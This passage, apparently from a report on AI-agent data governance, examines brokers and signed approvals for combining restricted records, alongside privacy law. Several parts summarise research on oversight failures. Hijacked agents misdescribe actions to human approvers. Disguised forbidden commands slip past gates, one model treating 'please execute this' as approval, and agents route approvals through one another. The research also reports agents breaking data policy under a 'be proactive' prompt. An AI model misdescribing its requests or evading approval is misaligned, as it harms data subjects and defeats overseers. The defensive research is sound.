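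They wrote 60 cases of this kind and 60 similar but harmless ones, and ran five models on them. The models broke the policy in 286 of 300 attempts at the risky cases. Adding the company's general rules to the prompt reduced this to 122, ranging from 15 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 51 of 60 for GPT-5.4 nano. The models had the rules but still lacked the facts needed to apply them. The standard prompt also told them to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which probably raised all these numbers.

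A simple scan for sensitive words and figures in the content caught about 40 per cent of the violations. Sentinel, which also had a database of people, documents and their restrictions, blocked 267 of 304 violations with five false alarms. It returned "clarify" for 10 of the 37 it did not block, and a broker would turn each of those into a question for a person.

These results depend on the researchers having made the database complete. In a separate test that began with perfect detection, they removed entries at random. Sentinel caught 86.8 per cent of violations on average with a tenth of the entries gone, and 51.6 per cent with half gone. Removing every label that showed whether a person or document was internal or external reduced detection to 40 per cent. False alarms stayed at zero throughout, so an administrator watching for errors would have seen no sign of the missing data.

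Ben's broker faces the same risk. To apply its rule, it needs a record that the notes contain health data, that Ana works for the company and that she may not read the notes. If someone copies the notes into a spreadsheet called "Q2 follow-up" without a label, the agent's request to read it will look routine. Asking when information is missing helps only if the broker can detect that it is missing. This is a reason to treat an unlabelled source as sensitive until its owner classifies it.

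### What a refusal gives away

A refusal can itself disclose data. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* gives an example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim, applied here to sick days. A database answers questions about groups but refuses any question whose answer would reveal one person's figure. Someone asks for the total number of sick days taken by three employees, and the answer is 15. They then ask for the largest of the three figures, and the database refuses. The refusal reveals that each employee took 5 sick days, because a larger maximum would not have shown which employee had which figure.

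The refusal reveals all three figures. If the largest were 9, for example, the other two would add up to 6, and nobody could tell which employee had which figure. An answer would reveal an employee's figure only if the largest were 5, because all three would then have to be 5. Since the database refused, each employee must have taken five days.

*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposed the solution. A simulatable auditor decides whether to answer a new question using only the questions and the earlier answers, without looking at the underlying data. After giving the total of 15, it checks whether any possible answer to the second question would reveal someone's figure. An answer of 5 would, so it refuses whatever the real figures are. The questioner could have predicted the refusal, so they learn nothing from it. The drawback is that some refusals are unnecessary,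 as when the real figures are 2, 4 and 9.

The same principle applies to a broker that asks for approval. If it consulted Hana only when the notes mentioned a serious illness, Ben's agent could learn about the illness from the pause, before Hana had answered. The broker should therefore decide whether to ask based on the labels, the recipients and the purpose, and never on the contents of the notes. Snowflake's error for a forbidden join avoids this problem because it depends on the choice of column, not on the table's contents.

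Group-size limits need particular care because a refusal can itself reveal information. If a broker withholds the number of people in a team with long illnesses because it is below ten, the refusal reveals that. A limit based on the size of the whole team avoids this, since Ana already knows how many people she manages. AWS Clean Rooms leaves out small groups without saying so, which hides some refusals. But Ben might mistake an incomplete report for a complete one, and a reader who knows that a team exists will notice that it is missing.

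Later research covers more kinds of questions and leaks. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes a method that handles a mix of totals, maximums and minimums. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* aims to prevent a questioner from using visible values to learn anything about related hidden ones, even a rough estimate. Neither method extends directly to an agent's written summaries, which have no fixed set of possible answers to check.

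### Turning written policy into rules

Many companies already have written policies on confidential data, and a language model can translate them into rules that ordinary software enforces. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) examined in *NOMOS* how often the translation goes wrong. Their system uses a language model to extract candidate rules from a policy document, then checks each rule, without a language model, against a description of the available tools.

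Structural faults appeared in 37 per cent of the candidate rules that a model derived from an airline's policy and 13 per cent of those from a retailer's. One policy rule required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The model turned this into a ban on every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could start. Other candidate rules referred to inputs that a tool does not accept or to tools that do not exist. NOMOS repairs or rejects such rules before they take effect.

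A combination rule could fail in the same way. A policy might forbid sending out a mixture of attendance and health data without the owner's approval. If the agent sends its approval requests as ordinary messages, and its request to Hana includes a draft of the summary, a literal translation of the policy would block the request.

Some faulty rules pass the structural checks, so NOMOS also replays its rules on records of earlier work. In one development test, the replay exposed a rule that would have refused 95.9 per cent of the calls to one tool in runs where the agent had completed its task correctly. A company could test a new combination rule on past tasks in the same way before switching it on.

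In simulated customer-service work, the compiled rules reduced the share of data-changing actions, such as changing a booking, that broke policy from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent for the airline agent and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent for the retail agent. The airline agent also took far fewer of these actions with the rules on, 116 compared with 353, but completed at least as many tasks. On separate banking tasks without attacks, completion fell from 79.2 to 70.8 per cent. The rules allow payments only to recipients whom the user has named or already paid, so they also blocked payment of a legitimate bill whose account number appeared only in the bill.

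Other systems do more to check the translation. Yu and colleagues describe FORGE, the later version of PCAS, which has a model write rules in Datalog and then relies partly on manual review. VeriGuard formally proves that its policy code meets a written contract. Such checks can show that a rule is consistent and matches its source text, but they cannot add a combination that the policy's writers never considered. The NOMOS tests involved bookings, orders and payments, so they do not show how accurately a model would translate a policy about combining data. Hana would still have to read the rule for her notes and confirm that it matches what she meant.

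## Who may approve a combination

When a combination rule requires approval, the broker has to send the request to someone who may grant it. For Ben's summary, that could be Ben himself, the owners of the two sources, a privacy or security officer, or the employees whose absences the summary describes. Hana owns the occupational-health notes. Suppose that Chi, who runs the leave system, owns the calendar.

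| Candidate | What they know | Their interest | What they can permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, who set the task | Why he wants the summary and who should get it | Finishing the task | Use of his own authority, within the owners' limits |
| Hana and Chi, who own the sources | What their own source contains and why its readers are few | Protecting their source | Release of data from their own source |
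| Privacy or security officer | The law, company policy and past incidents | Avoiding leaks | Whatever company policy leaves to the officer |
| The employees described | Whether the data is right and what harm it could do | Their privacy and their jobs | Use of data about themselves |

### Why Ben's yes is not enough

Ben is the easiest person to ask, because he is waiting for the result. His approval is useful evidence that he wants the summary, that Ana is the right recipient, and that the request did not come from planted text. But he has the most to gain from approving, and he cannot lift the restriction on the notes. Zhou and Zhang write that a task grant passes on part of the user's authority, and that resource owners set further limits. Ben may read the notes but may not give Ana access to them, so he cannot give his agent permission to do so.

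Zhou and Zhang separate evidence from authority. An agent can get Ana's address from a staff directory and facts for the summary from a document, but having this information in its context does not authorise a disclosure. A line in a shared file recording Hana's agreement is therefore not an approval, even if it is true. The broker has to look up the owner in a record that the agent cannot change and get the answer from her.

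### What Hana can and cannot approve

Hana can approve sharing specified information from the notes with Ana for a specified purpose. Chi's approval is unnecessary because Ana is already allowed to read the calendar. In general, the broker needs approval from the owner of every source that at least one recipient is not allowed to read. If all the recipients are allowed to read all the sources, no owner's approval is needed under this test. If the rule still requires approval because of what the combination could reveal, it must specify who can give it.

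Hana isn't allowed to read the calendar, so she may not realise that Ana could use it to work out whose illness the summary mentions. The broker can tell her that Ana has the calendar without showing her any of it.

She cannot release calendar data to anyone Chi has excluded, overrule a "refuse" in the combination rule, approve her own requests, or permit what the law forbids. For example, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a specific legal ground for using health data, and an owner's agreement does not provide one.

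A privacy officer can consider both sources together, which neither owner can. But the officer may refuse too readily, because they would be blamed for a leak but not for a late summary. Under the GDPR, a data protection officer's job is to advise and to monitor compliance. A data protection officer who approved combinations would have to check their own decisions, so a company should have somebody else approve them.

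The employees have the most to lose, but each can approve only the use of their own data, and the summary covers several people. They may also feel unable to refuse their employer, which is why European data protection authorities rarely accept employees' consent as a basis for using their data at work. As with requests to Hana, the choice of whom to ask must not depend on what the notes contain, because the requests would then reveal who is ill.

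### How many people have to agree

A task that draws on several restricted sources may need several approvals. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, distinguishes "all-of" authority, where every relevant person must agree, from "any-of" authority, where one is enough. It defaults to all-of, because a system that silently accepts any one approval will act without the others' authority.

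A quorum lies between the two. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) sets out a rule with an approval threshold k, a rejection threshold r and some reviewers who hold a veto:

- Reject if a veto holder rejects, or if at least r reviewers reject.
- Approve if no veto holder rejects, fewer than r reviewers reject and at least k approve.
- Escalate in every other case.

A request might have three reviewers, none with a veto, and need two votes for either approval or denial. If one reviewer approved, one refused and one did not respond, the request would go to a higher authority.

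The choice of approval rule affects both delay and error. Suppose three approvers decide independently, and each approves 80 per cent of proper requests within an hour and approves 10 per cent of improper ones.

| Rule | Proper requests that pass within the hour (%) | Improper requests that pass (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99.2 | 27.1 |
| Two of three | 89.6 | 2.8 |
| All three | 51.2 | 0.1 |

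The two input rates are invented, and real approvers influence each other. If the second approver assumes the first has checked the request, the second approval adds delay but little protection.

Owners of different sources should all have to agree to a combination. Under a quorum, if a task combined the health notes with the calendar and the training records, the other two owners could outvote Hana on the release of her own notes. A quorum suits people who judge the same question, such as the members of a privacy panel. Any-of approval works for Hana and a deputy who stands in for her.

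If every owner must approve, any one of them can block a request by refusing or by not answering. A deputy can keep absence summaries going while Hana is on holiday, but the company should name the deputy in advance. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses the comparable legal rule that human agents need their principal's consent before passing their authority on. The rule protects the principal's choice of whose judgement to rely on. The same work considers approval by chat message adequate for low-risk acts inside one organisation whose approvers keep within their authority, but probably inadequate for high-risk dealings between several parties.

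The agent's own signature should not count towards any of these totals, because an attacker who hijacks the agent also gets its signature. In *Quantifying Trust* (2026), a payment that an assistant agent requests needs the assistant's signature plus one from either the human or an underwriter. This is formally two signatures out of three, but only one comes from outside the agent.

### An independent second person

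Separation of duties means that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive operation. *ContextNest* (2026), a system for managing the documents that agents rely on, applies this principle to publishing. In its governed mode, reviewers cannot approve versions they wrote. The server interface that changes a document's status enforces this rule, so a faulty or altered screen cannot bypass it. *L3M* (2026) applies the principle to permissions by letting an agent issue grants to the agents it creates but never to itself. A broker would similarly reject an approval from Ben or any agent acting for him.

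*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measured a design with four roles. A planner drafts each action, a policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks a person, an executor carries it out, and an auditor reviews the records. The benchmark has 313 cases on a Windows computer. The attack figures below come from 117 disguised versions of forbidden commands, and the refusal figures come from 54 ordinary tasks.

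| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded (%) | Ordinary tasks refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3 | 0 |
| Gate that checks the command text | 43.6 | 0 |
| All four roles | 30.8 | 0 |
| Four roles, file check and sandbox | 7.7 | 11.1 |

The last drop came from the sandbox, an operating-system restriction on which files a program can change, not from separating the roles. Jing modelled the sandbox's behaviour for the full benchmark. Running 66 of the attacks against the real sandbox gave a similar rate of 7.6 per cent, but a different set of attacks got through than in the model.

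All the wrongly refused tasks had passed the gate. The sandbox then blocked them because its list of permitted locations was narrower than the gate's. Ben's request could be blocked in the same way if Hana approved it but the notes server still applied its old rules.

No human approver took part in these tests. Jing counted each request for approval as though the agent had granted it, so the figures don't show how well Hana would decide. Jing also gave three models a prompt requiring explicit approval before any dangerous action, and counted their answers in the same way. Together they let through 78.1 per cent of the dangerous operations. GPT-6 Astra treated "please execute this" as authorisation, which is a good reason not to let the model decide who has approved what.

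Jing repeats an industry warning that agents can get around separation of duties by sending approvals through one another. If Hana had an agent that answered routine messages, it could approve a request from Ben's agent without anyone reading the request. The broker would then record two identities even though no second person had reviewed the request.

Separation also slows a system down. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (2026) gives an example in which separate components need 27 exchanges to answer one question. It recommends physically separating components only where they need different credentials, trust, scaling or rates of change. An approver and a requester clearly need different credentials, so separating them fits this recommendation.

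### The Computer Matching Act

Some laws already require permission to combine records. In 1977 a US government department compared the federal payroll with welfare records to find employees who were receiving improper payments. More matches followed, and Congress responded with the *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988*. It covers computerised comparisons that check people's eligibility for federal benefit programmes, recover debts under those programmes, or use federal personnel and payroll records. The Act sets conditions for matches that other laws authorise. It gives agencies no new power to match records, as Ortiz notes in *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* (2022), a report for Congress.

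The agency that supplies the records and the one that receives them must first sign a written agreement. It has to state:

- the purpose, the legal authority, the justification and the expected results, including any savings
- each data element, the approximate number of records, and the start and end dates
- how the agencies will notify people, verify the results, secure the records and eventually destroy them
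- limits on copying the records, passing them on or using them for something else
- what the agencies know about the records' accuracy, and the right of Congress's auditor to inspect them.

Every participating agency needs a Data Integrity Board, a group of senior officials that includes the inspector general if the agency has one. The board approves agreements, reviews matches each year and normally requires evidence that a match will be cost-effective. A match between two federal agencies therefore needs approval from both boards. If a board refuses, either party can appeal to the director of the Office of Management and Budget, who may overrule the board if the match is lawful, cost-effective and in the public interest.

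An agreement takes effect no sooner than 30 days after Congress receives a copy, and it lasts at most 18 months. The board can renew it for up to a year if nothing about the match changes and both parties certify that they have complied.

People don't get a vote on whether their records are matched, but before an agency cuts someone's benefits because of a match, it must verify the result independently, tell the person and let them contest it. The Act also exempts some routine matches of personnel records, provided their purpose is not to take action against staff. If Ben worked for a federal agency, his summary might be exempt until someone wanted to use it to discipline staff.

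### When both owners agree and the law does not

A combination of data can be unlawful even when both owners have agreed to it. SAVE is a Department of Homeland Security system for checking immigration status. In May 2025 the department and the Social Security Administration signed an agreement to connect SAVE to Social Security records, and a week later they launched a version that states could use to check whole voter rolls. In June 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), held the new system unlawful and set it aside.

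The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids an agency to disclose a person's record without their written consent. One exception covers uses compatible with the purpose the agency collected the record for. The court found that checking voters was not compatible with administering benefits and work authorisation. The agencies had also published the required notices five months after the launch instead of 30 days before it.

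Because of this mismatch of purposes, some citizens lost their voter registration after SAVE wrongly identified them as non-citizens. People need not tell the Social Security Administration when they become citizens, so its records can still list them as foreigners. The agency regarded its citizenship data as accurate only for its own programmes.

The League of Women Voters (2026) had also made a claim under the Computer Matching Act, but the court did not need to decide it. The government appealed. On 4 September, in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the D.C. Circuit declined, with one judge dissenting, to suspend the ruling during the appeal, which it expedited.

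Other disputes concern the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which sought access to data across the federal government. *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (Trujillo, 2026), an account by a digital rights group, reports that a New York court found the government's personnel office broke the law by disclosing millions of employees' records to DOGE. The court has not yet decided the remedy. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that federal auditors could not establish the full extent of DOGE's access at six agencies. Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reports that a judge denied early relief to nonprofits opposing the health department's plan to share data because they had not shown irreparable harm.

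### Consent under the Digital Markets Act

Article 5(2) of the EU's Digital Markets Act is closer to a combination rule, because it requires separate permission to combine data. It applies to gatekeepers, the large platform companies designated by the European Commission. A gatekeeper may not combine personal data from one of its core services with data from its other services or from third parties unless the user has been given a specific choice and has consented. If the user refuses, the gatekeeper may ask again for the same purpose only once within a year.

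In November 2023 Meta began requiring EU users of Facebook and Instagram to either agree to the combination of their data for personalised advertising or pay for a version without advertisements. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million because it had not offered users an equivalent service that used less of their data. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would offer an option that used less data and showed less personalised advertising from January 2026.

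Hana should have a similar middle option. If she can only approve the whole request or leave Ben with nothing, she may approve more than she wants to. The broker could also offer her a version that gives Ana the total days of absence and leaves out the reasons.

The GDPR's purpose limitation principle applies more widely. An organisation must collect personal data for stated purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. Compatibility depends on the link between the old and new purposes, the context of collection, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for people and the safeguards. The company collected the notes to look after employees' health, so Ben would have to explain why telling their manager is compatible with that.

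### What an approval should contain

These laws make the basic fields of the request record more precise and suggest several additions.

| Field | Where it comes from | Ben's request |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and authority | Matching Act, GDPR | Explain a rise in absence, under the company's absence policy |
| Sources and fields | Matching Act | Leave dates, and health absences by length without diagnoses |
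| People and period | Matching Act | One team, past year |
| Recipient and onward sharing | Matching Act | Ana only, no forwarding |
| Start and end | Matching Act | One summary within the hour |
| Known errors and checks | Matching Act | Ben checks the summary before anyone acts on it |
| Deletion | Matching Act | Remove the working data once Ana has the summary |
| Effect of a refusal | Digital Markets Act | Ana gets a summary from the calendar alone, and the agent doesn't keep asking |

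In the authority field, the approver must confirm that they are entitled to make the decision. The field on refusals matters because an agent can rephrase a rejected request and resubmit it within seconds. How the broker displays these fields and ties the approver's answer to them is a separate problem.

### Where the comparison with agents fails

A matching agreement takes at least a month to come into force, while Ben's task grant lasts an hour. The volumes also differ. The Department of Justice's *Computer Matching Agreements and Notices* lists agreements for four matching programmes, with notices dating from 2023 and 2024. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) expects that one user could have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day. Few of those decisions would combine restricted data, but if a company's agents made 1,000 such requests a day and each took two minutes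 to review, approvers would spend about 33 hours a day on them in total. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the general point that oversight works only if reviewers can understand agents' decisions and keep up with their pace and volume.

Matching programmes are also more predictable than agents. In SAVE, the Social Security Administration returned a fixed list of fields, such as whether a name matched. An agent writes free text, which can reveal an illness that no field records. Hana also decides about other people's data, unlike a user who consents to the use of their own data under the Digital Markets Act.

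A matching agreement is therefore more like a clean room's pre-approved queries than a single approval. If Hana approved Ben's monthly report this way, she would have to name the recipient and set an expiry date. The report would also have to follow a set format, because she cannot approve a paragraph before it is written.

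## How an approval is asked for and tied to the request

The broker has a request record for Ben's summary, which needs Hana's approval. Her "yes" would be unreliable if the agent messaged her to ask whether it may use the health notes, although that would be the simplest method. The agent would write the question, so it could leave out that the summary goes to Ana. Hana would answer in a chat that the agent can read and perhaps write in, and nothing would tie her answer to the particular summary that Ana later receives.

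Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, set two tests that rule out such an approval. Even an agent controlled by an attacker must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must be tied to exactly the action the system then carries out. The first test comes from login security, where a code from a phone strengthens a password only if someone who steals the password doesn't also get the code. The second comes from European payment rules, under which an approval code works only for the amount and payee the payer saw.

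### Seven properties

Kodathala and colleagues break the two tests down into seven properties.

| Property | Meaning | In Ben's case |
|---|---|---|
| Agent independence | The agent cannot read, forge, give or reuse the approval | The agent cannot answer for Hana |
| Effect binding | The approval covers the complete action, and the system carries out nothing else | Approval of a message to Ana does not cover one to her deputy |
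| Freshness and single use | The approval expires and permits at most one execution | The agent cannot send another summary tomorrow |
| Trusted rendering | Trusted software builds the approval screen from the request record, and different requests look different | Hana sees the real recipient, whatever the agent has written |
| Non-repudiation | Anyone with the approver's public key can check what the approver's device signed | An auditor can check the approval without trusting the broker |
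| Scope integrity | A standing permission covers only requests that match its terms | Permission for one team does not extend to another |
| Flood resistance | The agent cannot obtain approval by asking many times | The broker limits the requests that reach Hana |

An approval with all seven properties can still be a bad decision, because the approver can agree to a harmful request that the screen describes accurately.

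### From request record to signed approval

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway called ASU (Agent Step-Up) to provide these properties. It asks the person the agent works for, whereas Ben's broker would ask Hana, but the steps would be the same:

1. The agent submits a tool call, with an explanation if it likes. The gateway turns the call into a request record that lists the tool, every argument, every recipient, the people and agent involved, and an expiry time. It writes the record in a standard format, so that the same request always produces the same text. The agent's explanation stays outside the record.
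2. The gateway computes the record's digest, a short fingerprint that a hash function calculates from the text. Changing one letter of the record changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same digest.
3. It checks the request against its policy. If the policy calls for approval, the gateway stores the record and gives the agent only a reference number.
4. It builds an approval card from the stored record and shows it on the approver's phone, over a connection that does not pass through the agent.
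5. The approver reads the card and, if she agrees, her phone signs a value that includes the digest.
6. The gateway checks the signature and keeps it as a receipt.
7. The agent returns with the reference number. The gateway marks the approval as used and carries out the stored record. If the agent has submitted different arguments this time, the gateway refuses.

The signature in step 5 comes from a passkey, a pair of cryptographic keys that a device creates for one website. The website holds the public key, and the private key stays with the person's authenticator, which may be a phone, a laptop or a security key. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the standard behind passkeys, has the website send a challenge, normally a random number. The authenticator signs it after the person gives a fingerprint or makes a similar gesture. ASU computes the challenge from the request instead:

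c = H(tag, h, id, n, g)

Here H is the hash function, the tag identifies the kind of message, h is the digest of the request record and id is the approval's reference number. The nonce, n, is a random number that the gateway uses only once, so two approvals of identical requests have different challenges. If the approver also grants a standing permission, g is its digest; otherwise g is empty. An ordinary passkey login thus becomes a signature on one request, with no change to the phone. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) uses the same technique to sign limits on what an agent may do, and adds a flag for actions that a person has approved individually.

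The card follows strict rules because it is all the approver sees. Its title lists every recipient. Each value appears in quotation marks with its type, and invisible characters are made visible. Names the agent chose appear in a separate part so that approvers don't mistake them for the gateway's own labels. The agent's explanation is in a closed box with a warning that it may be false.

An approver can also tick "allow similar". The resulting permission always fixes the recipient. It also fixes every other argument except those it explicitly allows to vary within a limit, such as an amount up to a maximum. It has an expiry time and a maximum number of uses.

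UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of course slides, adds a check just before execution. The request record lists the conditions that the approver relied on, and the software confirms that they still hold. For Ben's summary, the broker would confirm that Ana still manages the team. If she no longer does, the broker needs a new request, because Hana agreed to tell the team's manager. The slides also require that an approver's silence never count as permission.

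### What the signature depends on

Kodathala and colleagues modelled ASU in Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols mathematically, and proved several of its properties, including effect binding and single use. Most of the proofs rely on one or more of three assumptions: that the approver decides from the card and ignores the agent's explanation, that nobody else can register the first passkey in the approver's name, and that the web page displaying the card is honest. When they removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found a way for the affected guarantees to fail.

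Hana's phone signs a value computed from the digest, but the authenticator doesn't display the challenge, so she has to rely on the broker's page to show the matching record. The company therefore has to protect the server behind that page as carefully as it protects the broker's credentials.

W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) partly solves this problem for payments. The browser itself displays the transaction, and the authenticator signs the merchant's identity and the amount. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes passkeys, says this gives the recipient of the signature confidence that the payer saw and accepted those details. The standard is still a candidate draft, and it has no fields for a request to combine data.

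*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), an individual internet draft, lets the signature also cover a digest of what the approval screen was meant to show. An auditor could then check which wording accompanied the request. Schrock states that this does not prove that the words reached the screen intact or that the approver understood them.

### The channel between broker and approver

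A well-made approval card achieves little if the agent can approve the request itself. In *Context Kubernetes*, Mouzouni (2026) sets three conditions for the channel that carries a high-risk approval: it must be outside the environment where the agent runs, the agent must be unable to read or write to it, and the approver must authenticate separately. Asking Hana for approval in the agent's own chat would meet none of these conditions.

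The ban on reading matters most for one-time codes, because anyone who reads one may be able to use it. A passkey signature is safer to expose. In the Tamarin model, the agent can see every signature, and the proofs still hold because each signature is valid for only one request.

*OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) defines CIBA, a standard protocol that banks and login services can use to reach someone on another device. In one example, a bank teller needs a customer to confirm their identity. The teller's system sends a request directly to the customer's login provider, which returns a reference number and contacts the customer's phone. Once the customer agrees, the provider issues a token to the teller's system. Ben's case has the same form, with the broker in place of the teller and Hana in place of the customer.

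Auth0, a login service, offers CIBA for AI agents and combines it with the structured permission descriptions of rich authorisation requests. Fernandez and colleagues intended CIBA's basic message as a short text that appears on both devices so that the person can match them. Auth0's *User Authorization with CIBA* gives a limit of 64 characters, too few to name two sources, a recipient and a purpose. The structured description has room for these details but is optional, so a broker for combined data should require it. Auth0 also lets a request wait for at most five minutes. That is long enough for a payment at a till, but Hana may be in a meeting and miss the request, even though Ben's task grant lasts an hour.

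Kodathala and colleagues note two further differences from ASU. CIBA gives the requesting program a token instead of producing the approver's signature on the details, and that program supplies the details. If the agent's own software made the request, the approval would lack trusted rendering. The broker should therefore make the CIBA request itself, fill in the details from the request record and keep the resulting token away from the agent. If the company needs evidence that an outsider can check, it would also need a passkey signature.

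### What current agent products provide

Mouzouni compared the published documentation of four large company platforms with the three channel conditions, and none met all three. Microsoft's Copilot Studio can send the question by email, outside the platform, but the answer returns to the agent's workflow as data that later steps can read. Amazon's Bedrock can enforce policy outside the agent's code, but its user confirmations travel in the same session as the agent's other messages. The platforms may have undocumented features that the comparison missed. Mouzouni's prototype passed all eight tests of its approval channel, but the channel was simulated.

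Kodathala and colleagues examined ten agent runtimes, the software kits developers use to build and run agents. They ran small test programs on nine and inspected the released code of the tenth. The table gives the results for the three properties they could measure, counting each separate approval feature once.

| Property | Features measured | Present | Partly present | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
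| Effect binding | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Single use | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Flood resistance | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The OpenAI Agents SDK was among the three with effect binding. In the five cases where single use was partial, the approval had no nonce or expiry of its own, so it depended on the runtime's record of the task staying intact. Kodathala and colleagues also concluded from reading the runtimes' interfaces that none produces a signed approval that a third party could verify. Most store the approval as a yes or no.

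Agent independence was missing from almost all the runtimes because they handle approval in the same process as the agent. The audit looked only at the approval features as documented. A developer can add a nonce, a separate approval service and a carefully built card, but has to know that they are needed.

Some dedicated approval systems do better. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, the strongest outside design in the study, computes a digest of the whole action and accepts each approval only once. It relies on the surrounding software to limit the number of requests. Google's Agent Payments Protocol also binds its payments well, but its sample card does not guarantee that two different payments look different. The Model Context Protocol lets servers ask the user a question through a form. The form passes on whatever text the server wrote, so it lacks trusted rendering, and the protocol's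 specification steers sensitive requests towards a separate web page.

Uninformative approval requests are already a problem in everyday use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about agents and files. In 31 of them, the user was shown a command to approve but not what it would do to the files.

### What binding and a trusted card achieve

Effect binding gave the clearest results. In scripted tests, a hostile agent tried to use an approval for a different action. ASU stopped every attempt, while approvals tied only to the session stopped none. Binding makes this kind of misuse impossible, so the result doesn't depend on how attentive the approver is.

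The benefit of trusted rendering depends on the approver. Kodathala and colleagues used 609 pairs, each made up of an ordinary AgentDojo task and an attack. The agent described the user's task but requested the attacker's action, and a simple program acted as the approver. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Simulated approver | Agent's description only (%) | Trusted card (%) | Trusted card without the agent's explanation (%) |
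|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the screen with the task | 54 | 3 | 3 |
| Believes the agent's text if it is visible | 54 | 54 | 5 |

When the approver compared the card with the task, the trusted card reduced successful attacks from 54 to 3 per cent. The remaining 3 per cent were actions that the gateway's policy allowed without approval. These results are a best case, because the approver was a program that never overlooked anything. When the approver believed the agent, the card made no difference until the researchers removed the agent's explanation. Hana's card should probably leave that explanation out, since the request record already gives the purpose.

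Leaving facts out of the record is more dangerous. In another test, the agent described its actions honestly, but the simulated approver sometimes overlooked details. Attacks succeeded 6 per cent of the time with the full card and 20 per cent of the time with a card that showed only the payee and the amount.

Some companies already let a language model approve agents' actions. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models from nine vendors on 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. The models refused 30 per cent of the harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description and 98 per cent with the trusted card, and every model improved. For one email, all 15 models approved the request when shown the agent's description but refused it when shown the card, which listed a recipient that the description had omitted.

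The models also refused 16 per cent of the harmless requests when given the card, but none when given the agent's description. Most of these refusals came from how the researchers built the test. They had replaced message contents with placeholder text, and the models gave that text as the reason for 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those, the rate would have been about 2 per cent. The placeholders explain little of the improvement on harmful requests. If every refusal that mentioned one counted as a miss, the models would still have caught 92 per cent of the harmful requests.

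Using a separate phone made no measurable difference in tests. Kodathala and colleagues compared ASU with the same trusted card shown on the agent's own computer, where the user confirmed without a signature. The two performed equally in every AgentDojo test and in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons. The other three differed because only ASU offered "allow similar". However, the attacker didn't control the computer's display in any of the experiments, and that is the danger a phone guards against. The argument for the phone is therefore based on reasoning about compromised computers and on the value of a signature that others can check. Hana needs her own device anyway, because she doesn't work at Ben's computer.

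### How people respond to approval cards

No people took part in these experiments. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) supplies some of the missing evidence, and its subject is closer to combining data. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from individual invoice rows and then asks to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and the file has an ordinary name. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

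The Cumulative Consent Ledger is an approval screen that shows the user's original restriction word for word, along with the exact tool, file and recipient from a trusted record. It also shows the combined consequence in a single statement, in this case that the file came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. This statement links to the recorded steps behind it so the reviewer can check them. It describes what would happen without calling it a violation, which leaves the judgement to the reviewer.

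Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers into four groups, each with a different screen. Every volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved (%) | Harmless requests approved (%) | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0 | 91.7 | 16.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3 | 90.0 | 23.4 |
| Details, restriction and full log in time order | 32.5 | 87.5 | 38.6 |
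| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2 | 85.8 | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the study was too small to establish this. After statistical adjustment, the difference between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. People decided about five seconds faster when the screen stated the consequence. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps, whether or not the screen stated the consequence. One sentence may be too short to explain a long chain.

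Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, judging invented cases. Hana might do better because she knows her notes and has a professional duty to protect them. But she would see far fewer improper requests than the volunteers did, which could make her less watchful.

The screen can show a consequence only if the monitoring software detects it. In a separate test, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations. It flagged 69 of the 80 that depended on earlier steps, but only 48 when the researchers removed its record of which files came from which. When the monitor detects that its evidence is incomplete, Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the case to a person with a clear statement of what is missing.

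### A card for combined data

ASU cannot protect Hana's notes by itself, because Kodathala and colleagues exclude leaks through permitted reads from the scope of their design. Ben's agent is allowed to read both sources. An ASU card for its email would show Ana's address and the text, but not that the text draws on the health notes or that Ana could learn more from it by looking at the calendar. The broker needs one request record that covers the two reads, the combination and the message.

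Nobody appears to have published or tested an approval card for combining data. The card below is inferred from the designs above, and no measurements support it.

```
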